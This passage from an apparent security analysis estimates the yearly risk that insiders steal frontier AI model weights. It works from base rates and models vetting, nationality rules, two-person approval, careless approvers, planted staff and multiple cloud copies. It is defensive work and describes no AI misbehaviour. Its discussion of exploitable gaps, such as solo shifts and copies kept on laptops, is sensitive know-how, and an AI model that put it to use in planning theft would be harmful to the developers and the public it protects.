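Nobody appears to have published a value of p for people who can copy frontier weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so it evidently doesn't count the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models as thefts. But a count of zero is weaker evidence of a low p than it looks. If 1,000 people had access for three years and p was 0.001, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no thefts. An undetected theft would also leave the count at zero.

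Better data may exist but stay private. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers send evidence about their insider defences mainly to regulators, in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. That is reasonable, but outsiders then have to use rates from other fields.

Pentagon convictions give one crude estimate of the yearly rate of insider theft. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) counted 83 people arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017 of taking Pentagon material, or about 2.6 a year. *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) reported that about 4.5 million people held US clearances in October 2014. Dividing 2.6 by 4.5 million gives about 1 in 1.7 million a year. The estimate is crude because many of the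 4.5 million worked outside the Pentagon, some of the 83 had no clearance, and the count leaves out thieves who escaped conviction.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes derived leak rates from three exposed secrets, including the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. The rates range from about 4 to about 245 leaks per million people per year. He deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret, which lowers the rates, but he also used only exposed secrets, which raises them. Most of his leakers were whistle-blowers, who may have little in common with someone selling weights.

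| Source of p | Chance per person per year | Risk from a lone thief among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon convictions | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.01% |
| Grimes, lowest | 1 in 240,000 | 0.08% |
| Grimes, highest | 1 in 4,100 | 4.8% |
| Invented value | 1 in 1,000 | 18% |

The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of about 1,700. The invented value could easily be far too high for an ordinary cloud engineer. It could also be too low for someone offered $20 million by an intelligence service, because none of the published rates describes people facing that kind of temptation.

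Assuming that vetting halves p is also generous, at least for a simple criminal record check. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), found that 88% of the perpetrators had no known fraud charges or convictions before the offence. If a check had kept out only the other 12%, p would fall from 0.001 to about 0.0009 and the risk among 200 people from 18% to 16%. However, ACFE could study only people whom employers had hired, so its data can't show how many fraudsters the checks had turned away.

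Background investigators look for more than convictions, but they face a similar limit. In 74 of the 83 cases, Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that the person had taken the job to steal. Coworkers and others had better information later on. In 32 cases someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it.

### Excluding a group by nationality

Suppose a nationality rule excludes a share s of the staff, and each person in that group is r times as likely to turn as each of the others. The people who stay contribute 1 − s to the total risk and the excluded group contributes sr, so the rule removes

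sr / (1 − s + sr)

With s = 0.1 and r = 5, this is 0.5 / 1.4, or 36%. With r = 1 the rule removes 10%, but only because it leaves fewer people with access. If the provider hires eligible people to fill the empty posts, they bring back a risk of s, and the reduction shrinks to s(r − 1) / (1 − s + sr):

| Share excluded | Relative risk | Reduction with posts left empty | Reduction with posts filled |
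|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | None |
| 10% | 5 | 36% | 29% |
| 10% | 6 | 40% | 33% |

The sixfold figure comes from Nowrasteh's count of identified spies, which compares whole populations by birthplace and has the weaknesses described earlier. A provider could cut access by the same 10% by removing the people who need it least, regardless of citizenship.

The formula also assumes that a recruiter who loses a target gives up. Herbig found that 59% of Americans who began spying in 1990 or later had volunteered and 41% had been recruited. If the excluded group would have split the same way, and every recruiter finds someone else on the remaining staff, the rule stops only the volunteers and the reduction falls from 36% to 21%. Recruitment could account for more of this group's risk, because the main argument for nationality rules is that foreign governments can pressure their own citizens.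 If it accounted for 80%, the reduction would be only 7%.

Exclusion can even increase the total risk if it leaves too few skilled people to check each other's work. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, noted that a small guard force at a nuclear plant may not have enough people to keep two of them together at every critical post. The same could happen to a storage team. In the team of 20 with an average p of 0.001, excluding two people who are each five times as risky as the others cuts the yearly risk from 0.02% to 0.008%, as long as every copy still needs two people. But if the remaining 18 can't cover every shift in pairs, and each of them sometimes works alone at night, a thief can wait for a solo shift and copy the weights without an accomplice. The yearly risk then rises to 1.3%, about 70 times what it was before the exclusion.

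A provider could instead review staff with foreign ties more often. *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a mathematical study of airport-style screening, which found that checking people in proportion to their risk is no more efficient than checking at random, because screeners keep rechecking the same innocent people. Checking in proportion to the square root of risk worked best. With r = 5, each employee with foreign ties would get about 2.2 times as many reviews as a colleague without them, and the group would get about 20% of all reviews, compared with 36% if reviews were proportional to risk. The study assumed that screeners knew everyone's risk exactly, which no employer does.

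### Chosen pairs and careless approvers

The 0.02% figure for a team of 20 depends on two people turning separately in the same year. In practice, the first thief will look for a second. Friends or relatives brought in 11 of the 27 recruits in Herbig's group from 1990 onwards. On a panel at CISAC (2017), Stanford's international security centre, Sagan described how two bodyguards of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi arranged to serve on the same detail before they killed her.

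Two or more people took part in 49% of the fraud cases in ACFE's data, but other employees held only about half of the accomplices' roles. Vendors and customers held most of the rest. As a very rough guess, someone who has turned might therefore find a colleague to help a quarter of the time. For the team of 20, this raises the yearly risk from 0.02% to 0.5%.

Choosing the second approver at random makes a prearranged accomplice less useful. A thief with one accomplice among 19 colleagues has a 1 in 19 chance of being assigned the accomplice on each request, but a 66% chance of it happening at least once in 20 requests. Random assignment therefore works only if a refused request prompts an investigation.

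An approver who signs without reading can let a thief's request through just as an accomplice would, and is easier to find. If approvers miss a malicious request 30% of the time, the risk for the team of 20 is 0.6%. Adding a second approver may not help. Two approvers who each miss 30% of bad requests would together miss 9% if they worked independently. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 60%, together they miss 36%, which is more than the 30% one careful approver would miss. *Redundancy and Reliability* reaches this conclusion with a formal model in which people guarding a system rely on each other's effort.

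No one knows how strong this effect is in real teams. Sagan illustrated it by assuming that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so that a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, and the force's effectiveness no longer collapsed. He noted that no public data showed which assumption was right. A provider could collect its own data by sending harmless but suspicious test requests and counting how many get approved.

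The assumption that everyone has the same p fails if one employee is a plant. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that states are using both recruitment and deceptive remote hiring to get into American AI companies. If a state gets one person onto the team of 20, that person needs only one accomplice, and the risk rises to 1.9%.

Stolen credentials do similar damage even when all staff are loyal. Suppose hackers have a 0.5% chance each year of taking over two approvers' accounts in the same intrusion. This adds about 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk. Physical security keys and separately managed laptops might reduce that added risk, but deeper vetting or a citizens-only rule would not.

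| Team of 20, with two people needed | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone turns independently | 0.02% |
| A thief finds an accomplice 25% of the time | 0.5% |
| Approvers miss 30% of malicious requests | 0.6% |
| Hackers may take over two accounts | 0.5% |
| A state has planted one person | 1.9% |

The two-person rule is worth having in all of these cases. Without it, the team's risk would be 2.0% in the first three rows and at least that in the fourth, and a planted employee could take the weights alone. But the rule is much weaker than it appears in the first row. Making approvers read what they sign may be a cheaper improvement than another round of vetting.

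### A second copy in a commercial region

Now suppose the team of 20 guards a copy in a government region, where copying takes two people, and a commercial region holds the same model. In the commercial region, 200 people can each copy the weights alone. AWS says its sensitive operations need more than one approval, so this may be too pessimistic, but no provider publishes the number. If G and C are the yearly risks to the two copies, and different people guard each one, the chance of losing at least one is

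1 − (1 − G)(1 − C)

| Change | Government copy | Commercial copy | Either copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02% | 18% | 18% |
| Remove all risk from the government region | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Halve p in the commercial region | 0.02% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Require two people in the commercial region | 0.02% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Also cut its access to 20 people | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% |

The commercial copy accounts for nearly all of the risk. Perfect security in the government region would lower the total by less than 0.02 percentage points, so even the best citizens-only rule there would barely reduce the risk to the weights. Requiring two people in the commercial region lowers the total tenfold. Even then, the commercial copy remains about 90 times as risky as the government one because more people can reach it.

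These results depend far less on p than the earlier ones. At Grimes's highest rate, the commercial copy's starting risk would be 4.8%, still thousands of times the government copy's. The balance would change if the commercial region held only an older model that few thieves wanted, or if spies concentrated on the government region because they also wanted an agency's prompts.

The calculation should also include the developer's own copies. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them into data centres. If 50 researchers each had a usable copy, the yearly risk from those copies alone would be 4.9%, with both cloud copies at 0.02%. On these numbers, deleting the researchers' copies would reduce the risk more than a hundred times as much as perfecting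 security in both clouds.
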